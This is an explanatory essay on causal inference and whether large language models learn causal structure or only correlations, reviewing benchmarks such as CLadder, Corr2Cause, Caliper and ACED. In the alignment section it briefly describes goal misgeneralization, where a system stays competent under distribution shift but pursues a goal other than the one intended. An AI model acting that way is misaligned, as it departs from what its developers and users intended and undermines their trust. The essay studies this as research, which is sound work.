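# Do large AI models learn causal structure or only correlations, and does it matter for alignment?

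## Correlation, intervention and counterfactuals

Two variables are correlated when the value of one helps predict the value of the other. One variable causes another when changing the first from outside would change the second. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding its needle still would not prevent the storm. Causal modelling, a field shared by statistics, computer science and philosophy, expresses this difference mathematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the field to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and names two modern works as especially influential: a book by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, and one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

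Large AI models learn from text and other records of the world. Researchers disagree about whether the models learn what causes what or only what tends to occur together. This matters for safety because a system that relies on a correlate of what its developers wanted can behave well while the correlation holds and badly once it breaks. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argued that a system which only fits observed data cannot reason about the effects of actions, however much data it gets. Some of his verdicts on machine learning have not held up well, but papers on both sides of the dispute still use his vocabulary.

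### Structural causal models and the do-operator

In a hypothetical beach town with one ice cream stall, three variables describe each day: whether it is hot (H), whether the stall sells ice cream (S) and whether somebody drowns (D). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of all days are hot. The stall makes sales with probability 0.8 on a hot day and 0.2 on a cool one. The probability of a drowning is 0.10 on a hot day and 0.02 on a cool one. Ice cream sales have no effect on drowning.

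A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and with no loops. Here the graph is S ← H → D. Leaving out an arrow between S and D is also a claim about the town, that neither directly affects the other. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Heat presumably increases drownings by bringing more people into the water, so a graph with a variable for swimmers would put it between H and D.

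A structural causal model adds to the graph a rule for each variable, which sets its value from its direct causes and some random noise. For the beach, the rules could be:

- H = 1 if U_H is below 0.5
- S = 1 if U_S is below 0.2 + 0.6 × H
- D = 1 if U_D is below 0.02 + 0.08 × H

The three U's are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn afresh each day. They stand for everything the model leaves out, such as a sick stallholder or a strong current. In general, a rule has the form V = f(PA, U), where PA stands for the direct causes of V, its "parents" in the graph. The rules contain strictly more information than the arrows, since an arrow from H to D doesn't show whether heat raises the risk, or by how much.

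Now suppose a statistician has the stall's sales records and the coroner's records, but no temperature data. Of the days with sales, 80% were hot, so the drowning rate on those days is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084. Of the days without sales, only 20% were hot, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036. Drownings are more than twice as common on days with ice cream sales, which helps someone who can see only the stall guess whether today is dangerous.

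It doesn't help a council decide whether to close the stall. An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl writes it with the do-operator: do(S = 0) for a ban, do(S = 1) for a scheme that guarantees sales every day. In the model, an intervention on S replaces the rule for S with the chosen value and leaves every other rule alone. Half of all days are still hot, so the drowning rate is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06 under either policy. Without an intervention, an empty stall is evidence of a cool day, but a ban doesn't change the weather.

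The two calculations differ only in their weights. To predict from an observation, one averages the drowning rates on hot and cool days using the probability of heat *given the sales*, P(h | S). To predict the result of an intervention, one uses the plain probability of heat, P(h):

P(D | do(S)) = Σ_h P(D | S, h) × P(h)

This is the adjustment formula, which Pearl gives for the case where one recorded variable is the only common cause of the other two. It gives the effect of an intervention from observational data, provided that the graph is right and the data include the temperature. Without temperature records, the council could run an experiment, as randomised drug trials do, by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether the stall sells. This removes the arrow from heat to sales, so the ordinary correlation in the new records equals the effect of the intervention.

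Confusing the two quantities can lead someone to choose the worse action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case with the same structure as the beach example. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency she cannot detect, which causes her both to eat bananas and to get migraines. She gets a migraine on about 65% of the days she eats a banana and 12% of the days she does not, but if an intervention determined whether she ate one, the probability would be 26% either way. If a banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine −20, the observed correlation gives eating an expected value of about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she abstains. The do-probabilities give −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so eating is better. The correlation is accurate, but by relying on it she gives up bananas even though they don't cause her migraines.

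### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. On the beach, three questions that sound nearly alike have three different answers.

- Association, or seeing. How likely is a drowning on a day when the stall happens to sell nothing? P(D = 1 | S = 0) = 0.036.
- Intervention, or doing. How likely is a drowning if the council bans ice cream? P(D = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.06.
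- Counterfactual, or imagining. Yesterday the stall sold ice cream and somebody drowned. Would there have been a drowning under a ban? P(D_{S=0} = 1 | S = 1, D = 1) = 1.

In the last line, D_{S=0} is the value D would have taken if the ban had been in force. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as usually forward-looking and counterfactual ones as backward-looking. Counterfactuals therefore use evidence about the particular case. Working one out takes three steps. The first is to update on what happened. Given sales and a drowning, the day was hot with probability 0.95, and U_D must have been low. The second is to replace the rule for S with S = 0. The third is to recompute D, keeping yesterday's weather and noise the same. The ban changes nothing that led to the drowning, so the drowning still happens.

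That answer was easy because ice cream has no effect on drowning. A harder question is whether someone who drowned on a hot day would still have drowned had the day been cool. Under the rules above, a hot-day drowning means U_D was between 0 and 0.10, and a cool-day drowning requires U_D below 0.02, so the probability is 0.2. Now consider a second town with the same rules, except that on a cool day D = 1 if U_D is above 0.98. All observed frequencies and all results of experiments on heat or ice cream would be the same in both towns, but in the second town the probability is 0, because no value of U_D causes a drowning in both kinds of weather. Experiments alone can therefore only narrow the probability to between 0 and 0.2.

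Courts face the same gap. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 11% of people exposed to asbestos get lung cancer, compared with 6% of people who aren't. Ted was exposed and got lung cancer. The two percentages are only enough to show that the probability he would have stayed healthy without the exposure is between 0.45 and 1. The test in American civil law is whether the exposure was "more probable than not" the cause, meaning a probability above 0.5, so the percentages don't settle Ted's case.

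Each level requires more information than the one below. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) matches the levels to three kinds of model. A joint probability distribution is enough to answer questions about association. Questions about intervention require a graph whose arrows are causal, with the probability of each variable given its parents. Counterfactual questions require the full structural causal model, including its rules and noise. Information from a higher level can answer questions at a lower one, but the reverse is not true in general, which is roughly what researchers call the causal hierarchy theorem.

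### Confounders, colliders and changing conditions

Heat on the beach is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without either affecting the other. The correlation disappears when we compare only days that are equally hot. Among hot days, somebody drowns on one day in ten whether or not the stall sells anything.

Holding more variables fixed can introduce errors as well as remove them. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* lists what adjustment does in each of the basic shapes a causal graph can contain. Adjusting for a common cause removes a misleading link. Adjusting for a variable in the middle of a chain hides a real effect. For example, if heat causes deaths only by bringing more swimmers into the water, it will look harmless when we compare days with equal numbers of swimmers. Adjusting for a common effect of two variables, called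 a collider because two arrows meet there, creates a link between them where there was none.

As an example of a collider, suppose a local paper writes about the beach only when somebody drowns or the ice cream stall sells nothing. Among hot days, sales and drownings are independent, and the paper covers the 20% without sales and the 8% with both sales and a drowning. In its archive, every hot day with ice cream sales has a drowning, compared with one in ten hot days without sales. A careful reader who had already allowed for the weather would conclude that ice cream causes drowning, even though every story is true. The link comes entirely from the paper's choice of what to print. Text in general is filtered in this way, because people write down what strikes them as worth writing.

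A distribution shift is a change between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. Suppose two forecasters are trained on the old records. One uses sales to forecast drowning risk, giving 0.084 on days with sales and 0.036 on days without. The other uses temperature and forecasts 0.10 or 0.02. Then the council guarantees sales every day. The sales forecaster now gives 0.084 every day, although the true average is 0.06, and it can no longer tell dangerous days from safe ones. The temperature forecaster remains as accurate as before. Sales were a spurious feature, which is a feature that predicts the target in training but stops predicting it when conditions change.

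The sales forecaster can fail even if the stall operates as before. If the climate warms until 90% of days are hot, the true risk becomes about 0.098 on days with sales and 0.075 on days without, so both of the sales forecaster's numbers are too low. The thermometer forecaster still needs no correction. But if the town hires lifeguards and the hot-day risk falls to 0.03, both forecasters are wrong. Relying on causes protects a prediction against changes elsewhere in the system, but not against changes to the mechanism that produces the outcome being predicted.

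All of these changes are interventions on some part of the model, and Richens and Everitt (2024) treat the shifts they study in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* the same way. They also name changes that are not interventions of this kind, such as a new selection bias or a new set of variables. Moving from the coroner's records to the newspaper archive is one such change, because it alters every frequency in the data without altering anything at the beach.

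### How language models learn, and what alignment means

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network is given the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that came next more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, then train the model further to turn it into a usable product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods for this further training: more training on selected examples; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics and code where correctness matters.

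*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning at the level of association and multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner picks an option and observes the resulting reward, at the level of intervention. Under this scheme, next-word prediction is association, while reinforcement learning is closer to intervention because the reward depends on what the model did. However, the model mostly intervenes on its own output. For example, training a model with rewards for correct proofs involves no experiments on the outside world.

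Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers and users intend, including in conditions that training did not cover. In practice, a company measures alignment against a written standard. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the later stages of training as aiming for an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Distribution shift is a worry because a model may have learned something that only correlated with those values in training. One possible result is goal misgeneralization, in which the system stays competent under a shift but pursues a different goal.

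### Four senses of "learning causal structure"

People who ask whether a model has learned causal structure may have any of four things in mind:

- It answers causal questions correctly, for instance whether a ban on ice cream would save lives.
- It chooses experiments well and reads their results well, so that it can find out about causes nobody has told it about.
- It carries an internal state that tracks something in the world and drives its output. Researchers have looked for one in Othello-GPT, a network trained on move lists from a board game.
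- It relies on features that go on predicting after interventions, as the thermometer forecaster does.

Even in the beach example, a system can have some of these abilities without others. The thermometer forecaster consists of only two numbers. Its forecasts stay accurate under any ban or subsidy on ice cream, but it cannot answer a question or propose an experiment.

Suppose a neural network receives only the stall's sales, uses them to estimate the probability that the day is hot, and bases its forecast on that estimate. A researcher who examined the network's internals would find the estimate and could raise or lower the forecast by editing it, so the network does well by the internal-state standard. Then the council bans ice cream. On a scorching day the network receives sales of zero, estimates a 0.2 probability of heat and forecasts a risk of 0.036, when the true risk is 0.10. An internal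 variable can be real and affect the network's output even when it is based on spurious evidence.

A chatbot that has read statistics textbooks may correctly answer that ice cream does not cause drowning just by repeating the sentence, because the example is a stock one. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tested for this kind of shortcut. It took questions that spell out a causal set-up with its probabilities and replaced the meaningful names with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" X2. This left the causal problem unchanged. On yes/no questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small open models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The drop shows that a correct answer can come from the familiar words. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, so the result reflects their immediate answers more than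 what they could work out.

The gap between answering and experimenting also appears in much stronger systems. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested language models on two kinds of task in simulated worlds, each with a hidden causal model. In the first, the language model answers a question about a named effect or decision and can request data beforehand. In the second, a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has started to underperform, and the language model must find a fix and explain the cause. It has about 25 controls and 15 experiments. To pass, it must recover at least 90% of the best achievable improvement and give a mostly correct explanation.

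Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered between 79% and 90% of the main set of posed questions and decisions correctly, depending on the software used to run it, placing it in the top group. However, it passed fewer than 4% of the repair tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on repair with 43%, but scored only 41% to 77% on the posed questions. Much of Astra's apparent weakness on those questions may be due to the software. It scored 77% when it could write code in a single conversation, close to Gemini's 79% in the same set-up, and 41% when the work was split into separate stages. The software doesn't similarly explain Gemini's low repair score. Gemini could handle causal questions it was given, but almost never worked out which questions to ask about a broken system.

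Pearl's 2018 complaint combined two of these senses. He wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, and that most had no representation from which the answers could be derived. The first claim no longer holds. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly answered all 50 of the simpler questions, which included yes/no questions about causal effects in invented worlds. The second claim is about what is inside the machine, so neither a perfect score nor a poor one would settle it.

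## What can be learned about causes from passive data

Pearl's argument would apply to any text predictor, however large. The network reads what people wrote and never changes anything in the world, so its training data are all observations. Observations almost never determine what an intervention would do. Therefore, a network that learns to predict text cannot learn the results of interventions, and a better predictor has only learned more correlations. Pearl listed seven tasks as "beyond reach of associational learning systems", and he thought no change of training objective would help.

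The conclusion does follow from the premises, and the premise about observations and interventions is a theorem. The premise about text is much weaker.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Take only heat and ice cream sales from the beach town. On 40% of days it is hot and the stall makes sales, on 40% it is cool and the stall sells nothing, and the two mismatched combinations take 10% each. Two causal graphs fit these numbers exactly:

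- H → S. Half of all days are hot, whatever the stall does. The stall then makes sales with probability 0.8 on a hot day and 0.2 on a cool one.
- S → H. The stall makes sales on half of all days, whatever the weather. The day then turns hot with probability 0.8 if the stall made sales and 0.2 if it did not.

Now suppose the council guarantees ice cream sales every day, which sets S = 1. If heat causes sales (H → S), the probability of a hot day, P(H = 1 | do(S = 1)), stays at 0.5. If sales cause heat (S → H), it is 0.8, so guaranteeing sales would make hot days more common.

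The same ambiguity arises for any two variables. Because P(h) × P(s | h) = P(s) × P(h | s), either arrow can reproduce any joint distribution. A network that learned to predict these records would do equally well with either graph, and more records wouldn't change that. People reject the second graph because of what they know about weather, which they didn't learn from the stall's accounts.

With three or more variables, observations can rule out some graphs. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among the variables, including those that appear only when some variables are held fixed. The chain X → Z → Y, the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y are Markov equivalent. In each, X and Y are normally correlated but become independent among cases with the same Z, so we cannot distinguish the three graphs from independences alone, however much data we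 have. In the collider X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent but normally become correlated among cases with the same Z. We can therefore distinguish it from the other three, provided that the independences in the data are not coincidences.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved the general result. For a given structural causal model, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every model over the same variables that matches it on all lower-level questions also matches it on all higher-level ones. Lower-level data would then be enough to answer every higher-level question. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, no level collapses. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would be an exception with probability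 0. Between observation and intervention there are no exceptions. For every model, there is another that matches all its observational data but gives a different result for some intervention.

One variable can affect another even when the data show no correlation between them. In one of their examples, half of patients take a treatment, half recover, and the records show no relation between the two. A useless treatment would produce these records, but so would one that raises the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4 when everyone takes it, if the patients it would help are ones who never take it.

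The theorem holds for any amount of data and computing power, so scaling up doesn't avoid it. But it applies only to a learner that has nothing except the lower-level data. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking it as a "general impossibility result", and quote the adage "no causes-in, no causes-out". A causal graph, for example, is knowledge about interventions, and someone who has the graph and the temperature records can calculate the effect of an ice cream ban without trying one. It therefore matters a great deal whether a text predictor is given any causal information.

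### Text reports experiments

Many texts, such as trial reports, repair manuals, recipes and bug reports, describe somebody changing something and seeing what happened. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." The results of a randomised trial are still interventional data for a person or network that only reads about them. The argument that causes cannot be learned from passive data confuses two meanings of "observation": receiving data without acting, and recording a system that nobody has disturbed.

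Novels describe interventions. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) cites *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice drinks from a bottle, shrinks to ten inches, and then plans what she will do if a cake makes her larger or smaller. Scientific prose describes interventions more often. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives the example of a textbook sentence about how clamping one variable breaks a spurious correlation between two others. A model that learns to continue such sentences learns regularities that reflect real causes, because the writers understood those causes.

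Developers also no longer train models only on existing text. When a coding model edits a program, runs it and is rewarded if the tests pass, the edit is an intervention on the program and the test result is its effect. This training can teach a model what causes what in software, but not in medicine or economics. Rewards for correct calculations, such as those on causal graphs in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, add no evidence from interventions.

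Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested whether reading about interventions is enough by training a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol in an invented language. The language described 59,049 structural causal models, each with four variables and its own code name. Some strings contained noisy samples from a named model, often under an intervention, and others contained worked answers to counterfactual questions. For 1,000 of the models, the training data included only the samples. The network still answered counterfactual questions about these models almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.016 in the predicted value, compared with 2.2 for a baseline that always guessed the average.

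This result is a clear counterexample to the claim that next-word prediction can teach a model only associations, but the conditions were very favourable. The network had worked answers for about 58,000 related models, all with the same simple linear form and the same noise. In a family this narrow, experiments are enough to determine the counterfactuals, which is not generally true.

Ordinary text mixes reports of experiments with reports of correlations, and the two can conflict. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers on invented worlds in which a hidden confounder makes X and Y negatively correlated even though raising X raises Y. The network received four records from a world and predicted Y for various settings of X. When all four records came from interventions on X, the predicted effect had the right sign in 41 of 50 worlds and the wrong sign in 4, about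 as many errors as measurement noise would produce. When all four were observations, the predicted effect had the wrong sign in 29 worlds, but this is little evidence of a flaw in the network, since such records cannot reveal the effect.

The mixed case is more worrying. When the prompt contained two observational and two interventional records, the network got the sign wrong in 19 worlds and right in 18. Deleting the observational records mostly fixed the problem, so the network could use the interventional evidence, but the correlations overrode it. A version with 0.93 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with 32% reversals on mixed evidence and 6% on interventions alone. These networks are tiny by current standards, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will weigh experiments properly just because its training data include them.

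### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that text contains causal knowledge but deny that language models are causal. They describe a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem, which is that the training data may contain the causal assumptions that inference requires. For example, a scientist could measure altitude and temperature in many places and fit a model that assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. Those assumptions are strong enough to reveal which variable causes the other. The scientist could also look up the answer on Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues count learning from the measurements as understanding, but think that someone who only reads the article lacks it.

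They make the idea precise with a "meta SCM", a causal model whose variables include facts about another causal model. M₂ is meta with respect to M₁ if one can answer questions about interventions in M₁ from the observational distribution of M₂. They illustrate this with the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, with national wealth as the likely common cause. In a simplified M₁, three fair coin flips stand for wealth and two other factors. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is wealthy and has the first factor, and wins many prizes if it is wealthy and has the second. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. Forcing a country to eat a lot of chocolate would leave its chance of winning many prizes at a quarter.

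M₂ has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph of M₁ written as a table of zeros and ones. Anyone who reads the table can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to prizes and conclude that P(prizes | do(chocolate)) equals P(prizes), or 1/4. They have answered a question about an intervention by looking something up, much as they could with an encyclopedia entry.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. Proving this would require identifying the meta-level model that generated the facts in the text, showing that those facts are the answers with the lowest training error, and showing that language models give those answers. The researchers consider the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, and their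 experiments address only the third.

Some later results look like parroting. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, trained Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on sentences about the order of fictional events. When every sentence had the form "X preceded Y", the model learned the order of the names. It picked X as the cause in 93% of test cases if the statement it had to judge mentioned X first, and in 2% if it mentioned Y first. Varying the word order fixed this, but the model still mistakenly treated whatever happened earlier as the cause. It also could not infer "X caused Y" from "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened", and larger versions did no better. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) reports a related shortcut, in which models asked about the events of a particular story relied on what usually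 causes what. However, they handled long stories better when they only had to extract a causal graph.

But one result in *Causal Parrots* fits poorly with the paper's own conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains among made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. Presumably no training text gave the causal relations among these. A defender of the conjecture can reply that the training text contained many arguments of the form "A causes B, B causes C, so A causes C". That is surely true, but then the model is applying a general rule of inference to a new case, which is a good part of what people mean by reasoning.

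It is also harder than it seems to separate reading about causes from understanding them. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never run a trial. Zečević and colleagues define a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, regardless of where it got the fact. Their better point is that a model that learns from statements will also learn false ones, which makes it less reliable. Success on causal relations that no text has described would distinguish a model that reasons about causes from one that repeats what it has read.

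### Learning to experiment by imitation

Earlier work on teaching causal strategies had generally used agents that acted during training. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether purely passive training could be enough by withholding a causal link from training. They reasoned that a learner need not learn the causes themselves from its data if it can learn a method for finding them and then gets the chance to use it.

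The simplest environment has five variables, A to E. Each episode has a new causal graph, with new strengths for its arrows. The player first gets enough steps to set every variable once and watch the others, and is then told to make one variable as large as possible. An expert program plays by intervening on each variable in turn, working out the graph and choosing the best action. The agent, a neural network, never acts during training and only learns to predict the expert's next action from a huge number of recorded episodes.

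In every training graph, D had no effect on E, even indirectly, though confounders could make the two correlate. In the hardest test, D was the best variable to set to raise E. The agent, now choosing its own actions, earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched those of two rules of thumb, one of which was to repeat whatever action had produced the highest value, or two strategies based on correlations. It could not have been recalling that D affects E, because nothing in its training data showed this. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the agent also learned to experiment only on those five, even in combinations it had not seen before.

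Explanations mattered more in a harder environment, where objects differ in colour, shape and texture. Picking up the object that is unique along a hidden "correct" dimension earns a reward. The player can use a magic wand to make an object unique along one dimension, then check whether picking it up earns a reward. During training, the agent also had to predict short explanations, such as that the correct dimension was shape. Without these explanations, it learned and generalised less well.

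Explanations helped even when the training data were fully confounded. In one version, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. When a test separated the features, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on texture explanations chose by texture. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could supply what Pearl said was missing from systems that fit data, a reference to the world outside the data.

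They then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word, on a text version of the task. The prompt included four example games, and the correct dimension was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could apply the strategy when the third dimension was the correct one, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

These results are consistent with the hierarchy theorem. The recorded games were full of interventions, and the agent had to intervene at test time because passively watching the new system was not enough. The expert's play was also optimal or close to it, unlike the behavior recorded on the internet. The researchers also note that the graphs were small and had no loops, few experiments were possible, and the agent's inputs and actions fitted the task exactly. They expect active training to produce more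 robust strategies, and they consider confounding a difficulty for passive learners, as it is for human scientists.

### Language models in a known causal world

Unlike an agent that can experiment, a language model answering from memory needs to already have a correct causal model. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, examines what a language model retains from text about a world that researchers fully understand. The researchers invent a causal graph in which each variable is true or false according to a logical rule, turn samples from it into written descriptions, and fine-tune language models on these. Since the world is new, the models can't have read about it before. The tests cover simple prediction, questions about association, and questions about interventions.

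The models learned individual mechanisms, the rules that determine each variable from its direct causes. They also handled shifted distributions if the training text included some examples from them. They had trouble combining mechanisms into chains they hadn't seen, handling scenarios with a new structure, and applying what they had learned in one kind of task to a related one. The paper concludes that current models learn local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole.

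Difficulty chaining rules together especially hurts a model's answers to questions about interventions, because most interesting interventions have effects several steps away. For example, a model may have learned that heat brings more swimmers and that more swimmers lead to more drownings, but to predict how a heatwave affects drownings, it has to apply the first rule and then apply the second to the result.

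This looks like a worse result than that of Butkus and Kriegeskorte, whose network easily handled unfamiliar causal models. The most likely explanation is that their network was trained on millions of worked examples of the inference it later had to perform, on models made of the same parts, while the conference paper tested combinations that the training text had not demonstrated. *ReplaySCM* (2026) offers similar evidence from a different kind of test, in which language models see the results of interventions on a small true-or-false world and must write out its complete rules. They did substantially better when given a valid causal model to edit than when they had to infer one. Having interventional evidence is necessary for inferring the rules, but clearly not sufficient.

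### What the argument still rules out

Suppose a hospital has records of a new drug that nobody has tested in a trial or written about. A network trained only on those records could predict survival as well as anyone can and still be wrong about whether the drug helps or harms patients. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, survival is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who don't, yet 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. A larger network or more such records would not reveal that the drug is harmful.

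A language model might do better, because it could draw on assumptions from its training text about how similar drugs work and why doctors prescribe them. Statisticians also have to add assumptions to the data. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the whole field as requiring assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. But wrong assumptions may fit the hospital's records as well as right ones, so the model could give a wrong answer with high confidence, and it would take an experiment to reveal the error.

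Even flawless trials would leave some counterfactual questions unanswered. The question about Ted and asbestos is one of them, unless the model also has some information about how asbestos affects the lungs.

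## Answering causal questions in text

What a score on a causal reasoning benchmark can show depends largely on where the answers come from. Some benchmarks rely on what people already know about the world. For example, e-CARE and CRASS, both from 2022, contain multiple-choice questions about everyday causes and about what would have happened if some detail of a short scenario had been different. A model can do well on these by knowing everyday facts, such as that glass breaks. For other benchmarks, researchers invent a causal model and have a program calculate the answers, or take the answers from a passage that describes what caused what. Some recent tests require a free-form explanation, which has no single right answer and needs a grader.

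Much of the early optimism came from tests of general knowledge. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that language models could infer causal relationships from the names of the variables alone. As Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, the models outperformed traditional statistical methods. But the models were solving a different problem, since those methods work from numerical data and ignore the names. General knowledge helps an analyst draw a causal graph, but it doesn't help identify a cause that nobody has written about.

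### Questions generated from causal models

Zhijing Jin, Yuen Chen and colleagues released CLadder in 2023 to test formal causal reasoning separately from general knowledge. It has about 10,000 yes/no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each item as a combination of a causal graph over yes/no variables, a query, a program that calculates the answer, and a template that turns the problem into English. Some versions use nonsense words or causal relations that defy common sense, so that general knowledge doesn't help. Yu and Zhou report original scores of 62% for GPT-4 and 44% for the first LLaMA model, compared with 50% for guessing.

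In one CLadder question about a drug study, 71% of patients not assigned the drug have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Among patients assigned the drug, the figures are 76% and 8%. The model must determine whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol.

The story is absurd, but its structure is a standard one. An arrow runs from drug assignment to having a sister, and another from having a sister to low cholesterol. An unrecorded confounder affects the last two, so comparing patients with and without sisters would be misleading. Assignment is more useful, because the confounder doesn't affect it and it can affect cholesterol only by way of sisters. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. The calculation takes three steps:

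- Assignment changes the share of patients with a sister by 0.08 − 0.48 = −0.40.
- It changes the share with low cholesterol by 0.76 − 0.71 = +0.05.
- The effect of having a sister is therefore 0.05 / (−0.40) = −0.125.

Having a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 percentage points, so the answer is no. (Strictly, the last step also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, or something similar.)

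A model could also answer "no" because it has learned that sisters have nothing to do with cholesterol, which would be the right answer for the wrong reason. Or it could answer "yes" because 76 is more than 71. That answer is wrong here, but the same comparison gives the right answer on most CLadder questions of this type.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on causal questions that have neither numbers nor a story. Each item in its benchmark, Corr2Cause, lists the correlations and independences among two to six lettered variables, states that there are no hidden variables, and proposes a causal relation. The model must judge whether the relation follows. A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every graph that is Markov equivalent to the true one. For example, "A directly causes C" is valid if the list fits only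 the collider A → C ← B. If the list instead fits the two chains and the fork through C, the claim is invalid, even if it happens to be true.

Fewer than one in five of these claims are valid, so Jin and colleagues scored models by F1, which combines the share of valid claims a model finds with the share of its "valid" answers that are correct. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100. The best of the 17 models, a small one trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 33.4. Random guessing scored 20.4, and one GPT-3 model scored 26.4 by calling every claim valid, so none of the models could really do the task.

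Training on more than 200,000 examples raised the best F1 to 94.7. But that model's score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims, and to 67.9 when they reversed the alphabet so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Neither change affected the correct answers, so the model had mostly learned how the training questions were worded.

The models originally failed in part because they didn't find the right procedure. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, led models through the PC algorithm, a standard method for this problem, with one question for each step. The algorithm first links every pair of variables, then deletes the links between variables that are independent, either unconditionally or given other variables. It then identifies the colliders and works out whatever other arrow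 directions it can. This improved the results of all five models they tested, and the gains held when the variables were renamed and the questions reworded. All these scores predate the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out long reasoning before they answer, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems' abilities.

### Replacing the names

Yu and Zhou's full Caliper study, from June 2026, tested fourteen open-weight models on three benchmarks. The small models that did worse with placeholders were answering questions from CLadder, where Yu and Zhou replaced only the variable names. CRASS and e-CARE don't list their variables, so there they replaced every noun. The table shows the average accuracy of the nine larger models, with at least 70 billion parameters, the average drop in accuracy for the small models, and the drop for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that Yu and Zhou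 tested separately.

| Questions | Larger models, original (%) | Larger models, renamed (%) | Drop (points) | Small models' drop | DeepSeek-R1's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, interventions | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| CRASS | 91.6 | 62.0 | 29.6 | 27.0 | 15.7 |
| e-CARE | 81.1 | 63.0 | 18.0 | 11.1 | 15.1 |

Accuracy fell in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, excluding one small model that gave the same answer to every CRASS and e-CARE question. Larger models were about as sensitive to the names in CLadder as small ones. The effect also varied by topic. On intervention questions, the small models lost 21.3 points when the story was about vaccines and 12.1 when it was about smoking, but gained 8.8 when it was about water. On the question about sisters and cholesterol, a 14-billion-parameter model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.988, but switched to "yes"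 with a confidence of 0.547 when the question used placeholders.

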